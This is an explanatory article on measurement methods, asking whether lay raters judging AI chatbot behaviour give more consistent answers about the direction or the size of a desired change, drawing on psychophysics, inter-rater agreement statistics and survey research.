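# Asking lay people for the direction or the size of a desired change in AI behaviour

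## What is the difference between asking for a direction and asking for a size?

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems ask people to judge how those systems behave, and use the answers to adjust the systems. Many of these judges are lay raters, people with no professional training in the subject they are judging. In a direction judgement, a rater states only whether there should be more of something, less of it or no change. In a magnitude judgement, the rater states how large the change should be, or how much better one thing is than another.

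A judgement of size gives a developer more information than a judgement of direction, but lay people may judge direction more consistently. Someone can be sure that a chatbot is too timid without having a stable idea of how much too timid it is. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns lay people to one question or the other about the same AI behaviour. The evidence comes instead from neighbouring fields such as perception research, opinion surveys, mock juries and essay marking. Researchers in those fields ask people several different questions, and a result for one question does not automatically apply to another.

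### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. The chatbot declines to answer and recommends seeing a doctor. A researcher who shows this exchange to lay raters could ask them any of these:

- The direction question: should the chatbot be more cautious here, less cautious, or stay as it is?
- The size question: how much more or less cautious should it be, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more), where 4 means no change?
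- The rating: how good is this reply, from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good)?
- The pairwise comparison: here is another reply, which explains the risk and names a safer painkiller. Which of the two is better?

Unlike the other questions, the rating doesn't show which direction of change a rater wants. Two raters who want opposite changes might both give the refusal a 2, one because she finds it timid and the other because she thinks the chatbot should have told the user to stop taking the ibuprofen at once. An answer to the size question always includes a direction, because a number above 4 means more caution and a number below 4 means less.

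Answers to the direction question and to the pairwise comparison are ordinal, which means they give information only about order. Cardinal answers also give information about the size of differences. The distinction goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by what a person must be able to determine to build them. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, requires only a way of telling greater from less, and its labels can be changed in any way that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also requires a way of telling when two differences are equal. A ratio scale, such as length, requires all of this plus a way of telling when two ratios are equal and a true zero. "Cardinal" covers both interval and ratio scales.

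Numbering the answers to a question from 1 to 7 does not make them cardinal. A rater may see the step from 4 to 5 as a slight adjustment and the step from 6 to 7 as a complete change of policy. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and pointed out that averages computed on them are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. He did not want to ban the averages, which often lead to useful results. Suppose one pair of raters answers 4 and 7, and another pair answers 5 and 6. Both pairs average 5.5, but they want the same total amount of change only if the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7. Asking for a size may therefore yield little more than a direction and some ordering.

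### Why a comparison is not a direction

The direction question and the pairwise comparison are both ordinal, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other, because the rater compares different things. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both replies. For the direction question, the rater sees only one reply and must compare it with a preferred level, the amount of caution he or she likes best, so that either more or less would be worse.

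Clyde Coombs, a psychologist who worked on measurement theory, built a classification around this kind of difference. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Coombs (2024), the scheme distinguishes between data about objects in one set, such as two stimuli, and data that relate objects in two sets, such as a person and a stimulus. Coombs's model of choice places each person's "ideal point" on the same line as the things that person judges, so researchers can work out exactly what they learn from each answer.

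On a caution scale from 0 to 10, suppose a refusal sits at 9, a more helpful reply at 3, and a rater's preferred level at 7. Asked which reply is better, the rater picks the refusal, because it is 2 points from the preferred level and the helpful reply is 4 points away. Asked in which direction the refusal should change, the same rater answers "less cautious", since 7 is below 9. Both answers are correct. The comparison shows that the preferred level is above 6, the midpoint between the two replies, and the direction question shows that it is below 9. A developer who took the rater's choice of the refusal as a vote for even more caution would move the chatbot the wrong way.

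People may also be less consistent when asked for a direction than when comparing two replies. To give a direction, a rater has to remember a preferred level or make one up on the spot, and that level can change between sessions, while the two replies on a screen stay the same. Evidence that people compare pairs consistently therefore doesn't show that they would answer the direction question consistently.

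In practice, the two tasks are not perfectly distinct. Researchers who study perception have long worried that people asked to compare two stimuli are instead judging one of them against a standard in memory. According to *How does the human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?*, a trained observer who sees the same reference on every trial may build an internal template so accurate that ignoring the reference improves performance. The experimenters varied the reference to prevent this. Raters who compared a hundred replies with the same refusal could also start judging each reply against a remembered standard, which would make their task more like the direction question than it appears.

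### Consistency and validity

"Consistent" has at least two meanings here. Test-retest consistency is how often, or how closely, a person repeats an earlier answer to the same question. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's answers about the same item match. Both differ from validity, which is whether the answers track what they are meant to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's parallel terms: stability, reproducibility and accuracy, where accuracy means closeness to a given standard.

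Researchers measure test-retest consistency by giving people some of the same items again after a wait. This takes time and money, and as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* notes, it can introduce carelessness and fatigue unrelated to the task. If the wait is only ten minutes, a rater may remember the earlier answer, and "less" is probably easier to remember than "3". A rater may also have changed their mind if the wait is as long as six months.

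Inter-rater agreement is harder to interpret when people are asked what they want. Two people can disagree about the refusal and both be right, if one has a preferred level of 2 and the other of 10, whereas if they disagree about the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement can therefore reflect a real difference in taste, so test-retest consistency is usually the better guide to whether lay people can answer a question at all.

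Perfectly consistent answers can still be worthless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a judge that always prefers whichever reply comes first, and so has a perfect test-retest score and the worst possible bias. Two of the AI models tested as judges came close, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position. Similarly, a human rater who believes that all chatbots are timid might tick "less cautious" every time without reading, and two such raters would agree completely. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio) makes the same point about witnesses, who can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

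*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a way to detect this, also for AI judges. A valid verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and change when a small edit alters that property. The rater's answer should therefore stay the same if the researcher rewords the chatbot's apology, but change if the researcher replaces the refusal with a cheerful assurance that any dose is fine. A rater who always ticks "less cautious" passes the first check and fails the second.

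### Why coarse questions look more consistent than they are

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of items on which two answers match. It favours coarse questions, which have few options, because two people answering at random will match half the time with two options, a third of the time with three, and a seventh of the time with seven.

The same answers can be consistent about direction but inconsistent about size. A rater who answers the size question about the refusal with a 5 in March and a 6 in April has changed the size but not the direction, since both numbers mean "more cautious". Even someone who picked each number at random from 1 to 7 would repeat the direction about 39% of the time ((3/7)² for "less" twice, plus (3/7)² for "more" twice, plus (1/7)² for "no change" twice), but would repeat the exact number only about 14% of the time.

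Statisticians deal with lucky matches by subtracting them. Artstein and Poesio give the formula that the best-known chance-corrected measures share:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the agreement that researchers observe and $A_e$ is the agreement they would expect from chance alone. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people match on 70 of 100 items with two options. If chance means picking each option equally often, $A_e$ is 0.5 and the corrected value is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. With seven options, they would need to match on only about 49 of 100 items to reach 0.4. So 70% agreement on a two-option direction question and 49% agreement on a seven-option size question are about equal after correcting for chance.

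The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. S, used in the calculation above, assumes that all options are equally likely. Cohen's kappa uses the rates at which the two raters chose each option, which matters when opinion is lopsided. If two raters each answer "less cautious" 95% of the time and "more cautious" 5% of the time, they will match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items even if neither pays attention to the item. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance. Lopsided answers are quite likely in the example, since most people may well find the refusal excessive.

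Correcting for chance is not enough to make a three-option question comparable with a seven-option one. S is biased towards questions with more options, the opposite of raw agreement. If people ignore the ends of a seven-point scale, S is still calculated as if they used all seven options, so it underestimates chance agreement and comes out too high. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, S rose from 40% with two categories to 64% with eight, while the true reliability hardly changed. A researcher could therefore make either question look better by choosing between raw agreement and S.

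There are also weighted measures, which treat small differences between answers as less serious than large ones. A common version squares the difference, so a change from 5 to 6 counts as 1 and a change from 2 to 6 counts as 16. This is sensible for judging consistency about size, but it ignores the special role of the midpoint. Changes from 5 to 7 and from 3 to 5 both count as 4, but only the change from 3 to 5 reverses the direction the rater wants.

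### What a fair test needs

To compare how consistently people answer the two questions, the researcher first needs to collapse the size answers into three categories, so that 1, 2 and 3 become "less", 4 stays "no change", and 5, 6 and 7 become "more". Both questions then have the same three possible outcomes. Suppose people asked for a direction repeat their answer 80% of the time, while people asked for a size repeat their exact number 40% of the time. If the size answers, once collapsed, also match 80% of the time, asking for a direction has not improved consistency, and the researcher has lost any extra information the numbers would have provided. The direction question is worth using only if the directions people state are more consistent than the directions inferred from their numbers.

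Collapsing never lowers raw agreement, because every exact match remains a match and some mismatches become matches. Its effect on the corrected measures depends on where the disagreement was. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, proves that with three or more categories and less than perfect agreement, there is always a way to merge categories that raises S, and that merging raises S most when people often confused the merged categories with each other. Merging can raise or lower kappa. In one of the paper's illustrations, two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis, with a kappa of 0.21. Merging the three grades other than "doubtful" raised kappa to 0.42, while merging the three other than "probable" lowered it to −0.02. Collapsing will likewise make raters look much steadier if they waver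 between 5 and 6, but not if they waver between 3 and 5.

Researchers should decide how to group the points on a scale before they see the data, because the grouping can change the result. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, one AI model had a higher weighted kappa than another when a five-point scale was grouped into three categories one way, and a lower one when it was grouped differently. There is good reason to use a scale with "no change" in the middle, because the way to group its points is obvious.

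The rest of the design could largely follow *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). Shah and colleagues randomly gave each participant either a scoring or a comparing version of the same questions. They converted the scores to an order before measuring error, and counted a tie between two scores as half an error. Their ordinal task was pairwise comparison, so the direction question would need its own similar experiment.

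Ideally, that experiment would use the same people as well as the same items, since some people answer more consistently than others whatever the question. Each person would answer both questions about each refusal, then answer both again after a gap, which would be the same length for both formats. The order of the formats has to be random. Someone who has just ticked "less cautious" is unlikely to then choose a 6, so always asking the direction question first would make the numerical answers more consistent. The set of replies should include some that are plainly too cautious and some that are plainly reckless, so that a rater who always gives the same answer does not score best.

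"No change" is one of three options on the direction question and one of seven on the size question, and people may choose it more often when there are fewer alternatives. A mildly dissatisfied rater could choose "no change" on the short list and 5 on the long one, and give the same two answers if asked again. Collapsing the seven answers into three directions would not remove this difference, so the researchers would have to report how often people chose "no change" in each format, as well as how often they repeated their answers.

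## Why might direction be easier to judge than magnitude?

The main reason to expect direction to be easier to judge comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. People are very good at telling which of two tones is higher but surprisingly bad at placing a single tone on a scale. Some psychologists think this is because people have no internal scale, so every judgement is a comparison with something else. If that is also true of judgements about conduct, a rater's "less cautious" may deserve more trust than the same rater's "2 out of 7".

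### Telling two things apart

Weber's law describes how large a difference must be before people notice it. In *Weber's Law* (2017), the psychologist Donald Laming gives the usual statement. If X is the size of a stimulus, and X + ΔX is the next size up that a person can just tell from it, then

$$\frac{\Delta X}{X} = \text{constant}$$

Psychologists call this constant the Weber fraction. People are often said to "just tell" two amounts apart when they pick the greater one correctly 75% of the time. If the fraction for lifted weights is 1/50, a person holding 100 grams will just notice an extra 2 grams, while a person holding 1 kilogram needs an extra 20 grams.

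The measured fractions are often small. In *Relativity in Human Judgment*, Laming (2025) gives 0.8% for the position of a thread between two others and about 6% for the level of a noise. Laming also estimates that pitch has about 2,000 just noticeable steps between 100 and 8,000 hertz. Participants in these experiments judge only order, such as which of two weights is heavier, and are never asked how much heavier it is.

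### Sorting single things into categories

Although people can hear 2,000 steps of pitch, they can't sort single tones into even a few dozen categories. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard or saw one item at a time and had to identify it. In one of them, Irwin Pollack numbered tones spread between 100 and 8,000 hertz, asked listeners to identify each tone by its number, and told them the right number after every answer. Listeners never confused two or three tones. They rarely confused four, often confused five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen.

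Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting tones into six categories without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness (about five categories), 1.9 for the saltiness of water (about four), and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. The average across all the attributes Miller considered was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

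Making the tones easier to tell apart barely helped. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the amount of information in listeners' answers hardly changed. Someone who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another can't identify all ten when the experimenter mixes them. A finer response scale didn't help either. In the pointer experiment, some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100 and others could use only the positions that occurred, and both groups reached the same limit. A developer who replaces a seven-point scale with a hundred-point one would therefore probably not get much more information from each answer.

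These results don't show that a direction is the best thing to ask for. A question with three equally likely answers can yield at most 1.6 bits, and one with seven can yield 2.8. A rater with a capacity of 2.6 bits could therefore give a developer more information than a direction contains. Miller thought the findings on pitch supported psychologists' habit of using seven-point scales.

### Stevens's numbers for sensations

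Stevens, who classified the scales of measurement, believed that people could report the size of a sensation directly. In his method of magnitude estimation, the experimenter plays a series of tones and asks the listener to give each a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets a number twice as large. The experimenter may set the starting point, for example by calling the first tone 100, or let listeners choose their own. The experimenter then averages the numbers for each tone and plots the averages against the tones' physical intensity.

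Stevens found that the averages follow a power law:

$$\psi = k\,\varphi^{\beta}$$

Here φ is the physical intensity, ψ is the average number people give, k depends on the units, and the exponent β depends on the kind of sensation. Commonly quoted exponents are about 0.33 for the brightness of a light, 1 for the length of a line and 3.5 for an electric shock. Doubling the intensity therefore raises the average estimate by about 26% for a light, but doubles it for a line and multiplies it by about 11 for a shock.

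If the numbers measure sensations, people can judge magnitude after all. Stevens had some evidence that they do. He got roughly the same exponents when he reversed the task by asking people to adjust a stimulus to match a given number, and when he asked them to match one sense with another, such as the loudness of a tone with the brightness of a light.

### Laming's argument that judgement is little better than ordinal

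Laming argued in a 1984 paper and a 1997 book that Stevens's numbers do not measure sensations. Laming thinks people judge each stimulus by comparing it with the one before, and can tell little more than whether it is "greater", "about the same" or "less".

In 1980, John Baird, David Green and Duncan Luce published a pattern in magnitude estimates of loudness. When two successive tones were within 5 decibels of each other, the numbers people gave them had a correlation of about 0.8, so a listener who gave the first tone an unusually high number tended to do the same for the second. Listeners must therefore have used the previous tone and its number as a reference point. When the two tones were far apart in loudness, the correlation was much smaller. Listeners can't know that a tone is far from the last one until they have compared them, so Laming infers that they were still comparing, but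 much less precisely. That is what would happen if people knew that the new tone was louder but had to improvise how much louder.

*Weber's Law* supports this with an experiment by Louis Braida and Nathaniel Durlach. Their listeners identified ten tones spaced 0.25 decibels apart in one session and up to 6 decibels apart in others. Except at the closest spacing, the errors grew in proportion to the gaps, so a listener who was typically wrong by one tone at a narrow spacing was still typically wrong by one tone at a wide spacing. If people could judge the size of a difference, wider gaps should have made the task much easier.

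Laming must also explain why such crude comparisons produce a neat power law. Stevens usually spaced his stimuli in equal ratios, and his participants were used to thinking about numbers in ratios. Averaging many "louder" and "softer" judgements under these conditions gives a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. The exponents also depended closely on the width of the stimulus range, as they would if people used much the same range of numbers for any range of sounds. Individual estimates are about 100 times as variable as judgements of which of two stimuli is greater.

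Laming acknowledges a gap in this account. If people have one reference point and three possible outcomes, they should be able to distinguish only three categories, but they can distinguish about five. Laming's 1984 version allowed five outcomes by adding "much less" and "much more". That fits the data better, but "much more" is a rough judgement of size.

### The relative judgement model

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) presents a model that predicts individual answers and builds on the idea that people compare each stimulus with the last one. In this model, unlike in Laming's, people judge the size of the difference between the two stimuli, though with a good deal of error. The model applies to experiments in which people identify tones by number and hear the correct number after each answer.

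Suppose there are ten tones, and the last three were numbers 9, 4 and 8. The listener now has to identify the 8. According to the model, this happens in four steps:

1. The listener perceives the difference between this tone and the last one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. With tones spaced in equal ratios, the difference is +4 steps.
2. Traces of earlier differences contaminate this one. The previous difference, from 9 down to 4, was −5 steps. If a tenth of it leaks in, the listener perceives +3.5 steps instead of +4.
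3. The listener adds the result to the correct number for the last tone, which gives 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.
4. The listener has to turn this into one of the available answers, which adds random error. Because the new tone was higher than number 4, only 5 to 10 are possible. The more answers remain, the larger the error.

As a formula, the answer before rounding is

$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D_n}{\lambda} + \rho Z$$

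where $F_{n-1}$ is the correct number for the last tone, $D_n$ is the contaminated difference, λ converts differences into steps on the answer scale, ρ is the number of answers still possible, and Z is random noise.

The model explains why spreading the tones out hardly helps, because most of the error comes from choosing an answer, not from hearing the tone. It also predicts that people do better at the ends of the range, where fewer answers are possible, than in the middle. In the example, the answer of 7.5 is too close to the last tone (4) and too far from the one before it (9). The model predicts both biases, and experiments regularly find them.

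To test these predictions together, Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify tones from sets of six, eight or ten, with 840 tones for each student. All the predicted effects appeared, and 100 of the 119 students whose data were kept showed every one of them. Whether the set had six tones or ten, the students transmitted only 1.3 to 1.5 bits per answer, which is equivalent to sorting the tones without error into fewer than three categories. By this estimate, which is much lower than Pollack's, a three-option question could capture nearly everything a listener knows about which tone was played.

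The students placed a tone on the wrong side of the one before it in only 1.2% of answers. This is probably the clearest evidence in psychophysics that people can know the direction of a difference without knowing its size. But the students were asked only for numbers, and Stewart and colleagues worked out the directions from them. So the result also shows that people can get the direction right when asked for a number, and it gives no reason to think that a separate direction question would have produced fewer errors.

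A second experiment tested whether people use the last answer as a reference. The researchers told 19 students a wrong number on 5% of trials, always off by one. On average, this moved the next answer by 0.57 of a step in the same direction. This happened even when the false number matched the student's own mistake, so the students could not simply have been correcting themselves. The model predicts a shift of a whole step, and the researchers suggest that the shift was smaller because the students also remembered the tone before last.

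### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Experiments on prices show a similar pattern outside perception. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students wrote down the last two digits of their US social security numbers and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. Their answers had real stakes, because a random draw decided whether each student would actually buy something and which answer would count.

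The digits have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard, but they strongly affected the prices. Students with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They could rank the products within each category without having a stable idea of how much each was worth to them.

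Uncertainty about the products can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would need to hear it again. The researchers first asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50. The 50-cent group then asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions. The starting level was arbitrary, but people were consistent about the relative size of their prices as well as the order, which a purely ordinal account does not explain.

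Some of that consistency probably comes from memory. Someone who has just asked for 40 cents to listen to 30 seconds of noise knows to ask for more for 60 seconds. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of household goods in which the difference between the prices of a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as large when the same people priced both as when different people priced each. Raters who score a batch of chatbot replies in one sitting may likewise look more consistent than they would if each saw only one reply.

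The arbitrary starting point did not seem to affect rankings. When 90 students named a price for listening to a noise after seeing an amount based on their social security numbers, those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average and the others for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the two groups put it in about the same place.

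### Objections

Stevens's defenders can point out that averages of magnitude estimates are reproducible. People give very different numbers to the same tone but, as Ariely and colleagues note, the ratios between each person's numbers are fairly similar across people. Even if Laming is right that these averages are built from crude comparisons, they may be useful to someone who wants to know the size of a change and can ask many people. Averages of direction judgements can also yield sizes, through methods such as "staircase" procedures, which adjust a stimulus after each answer, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone's scaling.

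But the averages depend on context. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, asked people to estimate the areas of triangles, using instructions like those other researchers had designed to minimise context effects. They concluded that even these "absolute" estimates were relative.

Other psychologists doubt that people rely only on the last stimulus. In some rival models, people remember the ends of the range and measure from them. In others, they store many past examples and find the closest match. Brown, Marley and Lacouture pointed out in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that the relative judgement model does not predict how long people take to answer. They also found that answers became more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, which is hard to explain if people judge every stimulus against the last one. Stewart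 replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, although it underestimates the size of the improvement. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, a later paper with two further experiments, presents evidence against relative judgement in these tasks.

People clearly have some long-term memory for magnitudes. Stewart and colleagues describe studies in which experimenters changed the loudness of the whole set of tones from one day to the next, and people's answers were biased towards the previous day's scale. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews later accepted that people need long-term knowledge of the categories when the stimuli are unevenly spaced, but argued that this knowledge need not include a direct link between each magnitude and its label.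 People also seem to use a long-term standard more when the instructions suggest one, which matters for raters because a developer can describe a standard or give examples of it.

Comparisons shift with context too. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two imaginary politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. When each person saw only one politician, the first got better ratings, probably because people didn't know whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. So an easy comparison can rank options differently from separate ratings, and it isn't obvious which ranking a developer should use.

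### From tones to conduct

Laming warns that results with tones may not apply to tasks such as marking exam scripts. But Laming also points out that the same teachers could judge both, so any difference in results must come from the material. This reasoning also applies to people who judge chatbots.

The results on comparing two stimuli apply most naturally to pairwise comparison. The direction question requires people to judge against a standard in memory, and some evidence suggests they can. In 1928, Ernest Wever and Karl Zener asked people to judge whether weights were heavy or light without giving them the standard weight each time. Laming reports that the answers were about as precise as when people had the standard. The earlier weights in the series seem to have made up for the missing standard.

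Other evidence is less encouraging. In an experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, people sorted tones into "low" and "high". Although they had to remember only one boundary, they were accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to classify it, for example when it was lower than a tone they knew to be low. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, that the order of items strongly affected how people classified them. Raters who see an extremely timid reply just before the ibuprofen refusal may therefore find the refusal less timid than they otherwise would, whether they answer with a direction or a number.

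Raters of conduct also lack the feedback that most of these experiments provided, because nobody can tell them the correct amount of caution after each reply. Stewart and colleagues assume that people without feedback treat their own last answer as correct. In their simulation of this, answers carried 0.73 bits of information about the current tone, down from 1.23 with feedback, and depended much more on the previous answer. If raters behave similarly, their numbers could drift over a session. Showing each rater the replies in a different random order would at least keep the drift from affecting everyone's answers to a given reply in the same way.

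Miller's limit applies to things that vary in only one way, so it may be less of a problem for a chatbot's conduct, which varies in many. When Pollack and a colleague varied tones in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and location, listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds. But being able to distinguish many kinds of reply doesn't necessarily enable a rater to place one precisely on a single scale of caution. In Miller's data, people judged each attribute less accurately as the number of attributes grew. Lockhead argues in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative* that people judge things in relation to contexts and memories, so the laws of Weber and Stevens are not general. According to Stewart and colleagues, Lockhead also thinks that people compare whole objects and can't isolate a single attribute. If so, a rater who says "less cautious" may partly be reacting to the reply's tone or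 length.

Whether one tone is louder than another doesn't depend on the listener's preferences, but whether a refusal is too cautious depends on what each rater wants, and that may be vague. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than a single value. They can easily decide whether to buy at a price outside the range, but inside it almost anything can change their decision. In one of their experiments, 44 students heard an unpleasant noise, and the researchers asked half of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and the other half whether they would for 90 cents. At 10 cents 55% said yes, compared with 73% at 90 cents, which is a small difference for a ninefold increase in pay and could have been chance with so few people. By the third noise, when the students had been offered several amounts, the figures were 41% and 82%.

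The students only had to say yes or no, which is closer to judging direction than size. Their first answers were still poor because they had no clear standard to compare the offer with. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, questions whether people always know if an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. For the ibuprofen refusal, this suggests that raters will answer the same way each time if the reply is far more cautious than anything they would accept. If the reply is within the range they find acceptable, "more" or "less" could be as arbitrary as a number.

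## Are lay people's answers about policy and blame steadier when no amount is asked?

Lay people answering surveys on public policy make much the same kind of judgement as someone judging a chatbot. To say what the government should do about defence spending, a person has to compare current spending with the level they prefer, and can answer with a direction ("less") or a size ("a lot less"). Survey researchers have tested how often people repeat such answers weeks later. The main experiments use questions that ask for the direction first and then the size, so they test whether separating the two judgements helps, but not what happens when researchers stop asking for the size.

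### Direction first, intensity second

Survey researchers call this two-step format a branching question. For the ibuprofen refusal, they would first ask whether the chatbot should be more cautious, less cautious or as cautious as it is now. A rater who says "less" would then choose between a lot less, somewhat less and a little less. Together, the two answers place the rater on a seven-point scale that the rater never sees.

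The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent suspected that branching explained why American voters in the National Election Studies repeated their party identification from one interview to the next more often than their views on policy. Political scientists had concluded that party loyalty was the more stable attitude. But the interviewers asked about party in two steps, first which party and then how strongly, while in the 1970s and 1980s they asked about policy in one step, on a seven-point scale with words only at the ends.

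Krosnick and Berent (1990) reported four experiments on this question in *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* and published them in a journal in 1993. They randomly assigned people to one of the two formats, asked them the same questions again one to three months later, and counted identical answers.

In the first experiment, interviewers telephoned residents of Columbus, Ohio, and 63 people completed both interviews. The questions covered party, ideology, aid to minorities, defence spending and US involvement in Central America. People asked branching questions repeated 61.9% of their answers in the second interview, compared with 38.5% for people given end-labelled scales. The gain was 40 percentage points for party identification and 23 to 26 points for each policy question, but only 3 points for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

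The other three experiments also favoured branching:

| Experiment | People | How they answered | Identical answers, end-labelled scale | Identical answers, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 Columbus residents | Telephone | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 494 adults across the US | Telephone | 44.3% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 77 students | Written questionnaire | 45.9% | 63.3% |
| 4 | Just over 100 students | Face to face, with answer cards | 58.9% | 68.0% |

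Krosnick and Berent used the written questionnaires to check whether people on the telephone had forgotten which end of the scale was which. The gap remained when students could see the scale. They also asked these students whether they remembered their earlier answers. Of those given branching questions, 64% said they did, compared with 39% of the others. But students who said they remembered were not significantly more consistent than those who said they didn't, so memory seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

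In the national survey, branching helped people at every level of education. Some people could also say that they hadn't thought much about the topic. Offering this option raised the share of "don't know" answers from 2.5% to 10.7%, but the remaining answers were not significantly more consistent. Letting unsure raters say they don't know may therefore improve consistency less than a developer would expect.

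### Branching or labels?

The branching questions in the first three experiments also differed from the scales in having a verbal label on every answer. In the fourth experiment, Krosnick and Berent added a group who used a seven-point scale with every point labelled in words. These students repeated 57.8% of their answers, about the same as students whose scale had words only at the ends. Krosnick and Berent concluded that the difference in consistency came from the branching rather than the labels.

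The fourth experiment, however, gives little support to branching for questions about what the government should do. Across the three policy questions, students given branching questions repeated 59.0% of their answers, and those given the ordinary end-labelled scale repeated 58.1%. A large gain on social programmes offset losses on defence and Central America. The overall advantage over the fully labelled scale only just reached statistical significance. The test also appears to have counted each student's five answers as if they came from five different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

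The topic mattered at least as much as the format. With branching questions, 94% of the students gave the same party identification twice, but only 46% gave the same answer about Central America. Most people have probably given even less thought to how cautious a chatbot should be than those students had given to Central America.

### Why people near the middle gained most

In the first experiment, people with extreme views were fairly consistent in either format. Those who first answered 1 or 7 gave the same answer again 62% of the time on the scale and 77% of the time with branching, a difference that could have been chance. The rates were 28% on the scale and 62% with branching for people who first answered 2 or 6, and 13% and 47% for those who first answered 3 or 5.

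Krosnick and Berent first thought that labels helped these people, because a scale labelled only at its ends has no words in the middle. After the fourth experiment ruled that out, they proposed that branching spares people some difficult choices. For example, a woman who calls herself an independent and then says she leans Republican never has to choose between "independent but closer to Republicans" and the next point on the scale, "not very strong Republican".

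This explanation works for party identification, but not for the policy questions in the experiment it is supposed to explain. In that experiment, people who wanted less defence spending had to choose between a lot less, somewhat less and a little less, which Krosnick and Berent scored as 1, 2 and 3. They still had to choose between neighbouring points, as they would have on the scale.

Krosnick and Berent also mention an older theory that people often know the range their attitude falls in but not the exact point. If a rater's range runs from "a little less cautious" to "a lot less cautious", the rater will give the same direction every time but not the same number. If it runs from "a little less" to "a little more", the direction will change too.

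The published figures count only exact matches on seven points, so they can't be used to work out how often each of these happened. In the national survey, 44% of answers on the scale matched exactly. Suppose another 40% of the scale answers and 27% of the branching answers changed without crossing the midpoint. Both groups would then have repeated their direction about 84% of the time, and branching would have made only the sizes steadier. For a developer who wants only directions, the first step of a branching question would then be no better than a seven-point scale.

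### Later experiments on branching

Other survey researchers were less convinced of the benefits of branching. *Do branched rating scales have better test-retest reliability than unbranched scales* (2013), a conference paper about a British household survey, noted that major surveys had adopted branching although the evidence for it was "quite meagre". In *A comparison of branched versus unbranched rating scales*, Gilbert (2015) used an experiment in the same survey and found that people given branching questions gave more extreme answers and took longer, but the differences in reliability and validity were "less clear cut".

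The extreme answers affect how to interpret the American results, because people's two answers match by luck more often when answers bunch together. Suppose 35% of people always repeat their answer and everyone else picks at random. If the guessers choose all seven points equally often, 44% of all answers will match. If 30% of guesses go to each end of the scale and 8% to each of the five points between, 49% will match, although nobody is surer of their opinion. Krosnick and Berent counted exact matches because correlations depend on how answers are distributed, but exact matches depend on it too.

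Branching also did not improve validity in a setting closer to chatbots. Sedley (2022), in *Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale*, randomly assigned users of software products to different versions of a satisfaction survey. Some answered on an ordinary five-point scale. Others said whether they were satisfied, dissatisfied or neither, and then how strongly. Sedley checked the answers against what the users did in the product and found that branching worked about as well as the ordinary scale. Sedley advised against branching because it takes two questions instead of one.

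### What the second answer adds

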